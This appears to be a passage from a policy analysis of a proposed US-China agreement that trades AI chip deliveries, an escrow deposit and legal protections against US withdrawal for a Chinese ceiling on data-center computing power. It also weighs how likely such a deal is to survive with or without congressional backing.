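- **Limits.** China accepts a ceiling on the total computing power in its data centers. Aarne and Petrie think that good tracking of the chip supply would be enough to enforce such a ceiling, so it would not have to wait for new security hardware.
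- **Exit.** Washington can stop deliveries only after two failed inspections in a row, a finding of breach by a three-member panel and a year's notice. The law also bars BIS from taking back the same relief through a new rule.
- **Money.** Washington deposits half the price of the chips, about $5 billion at $25,000 each, with a bank in a third country. It recovers the money in stages as it delivers.
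- **Retaliation.** If deliveries fall short, China's ceiling rises in small steps, and China may slow its mineral licenses to match.

If the early chips, the spare parts and the deposit together halved L to 6, Beijing would need only a 60% chance each year that the deal survived. The law and the threat of retaliation should make survival more likely.

The law is the weakest point because much of the rest depends on it. Without it, BIS could still revoke the licenses, no agency could safely promise the money, and Washington could withdraw without notice. Congress would also have to restrict the president's emergency powers, or he could use them to block chips that the law required BIS to license. As of December 9, 2026, Congress was instead about to vote on new limits on chip sales in the defense bill.

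A president who gave up on Congress could still deliver chips and spare parts early, within whatever limits the bill set, and accept Chinese limits that expired in stages. If that reduced L only to 8, Beijing would need the relief to have a 67% chance of surviving each year, and the next president could end the deliveries on his first day.
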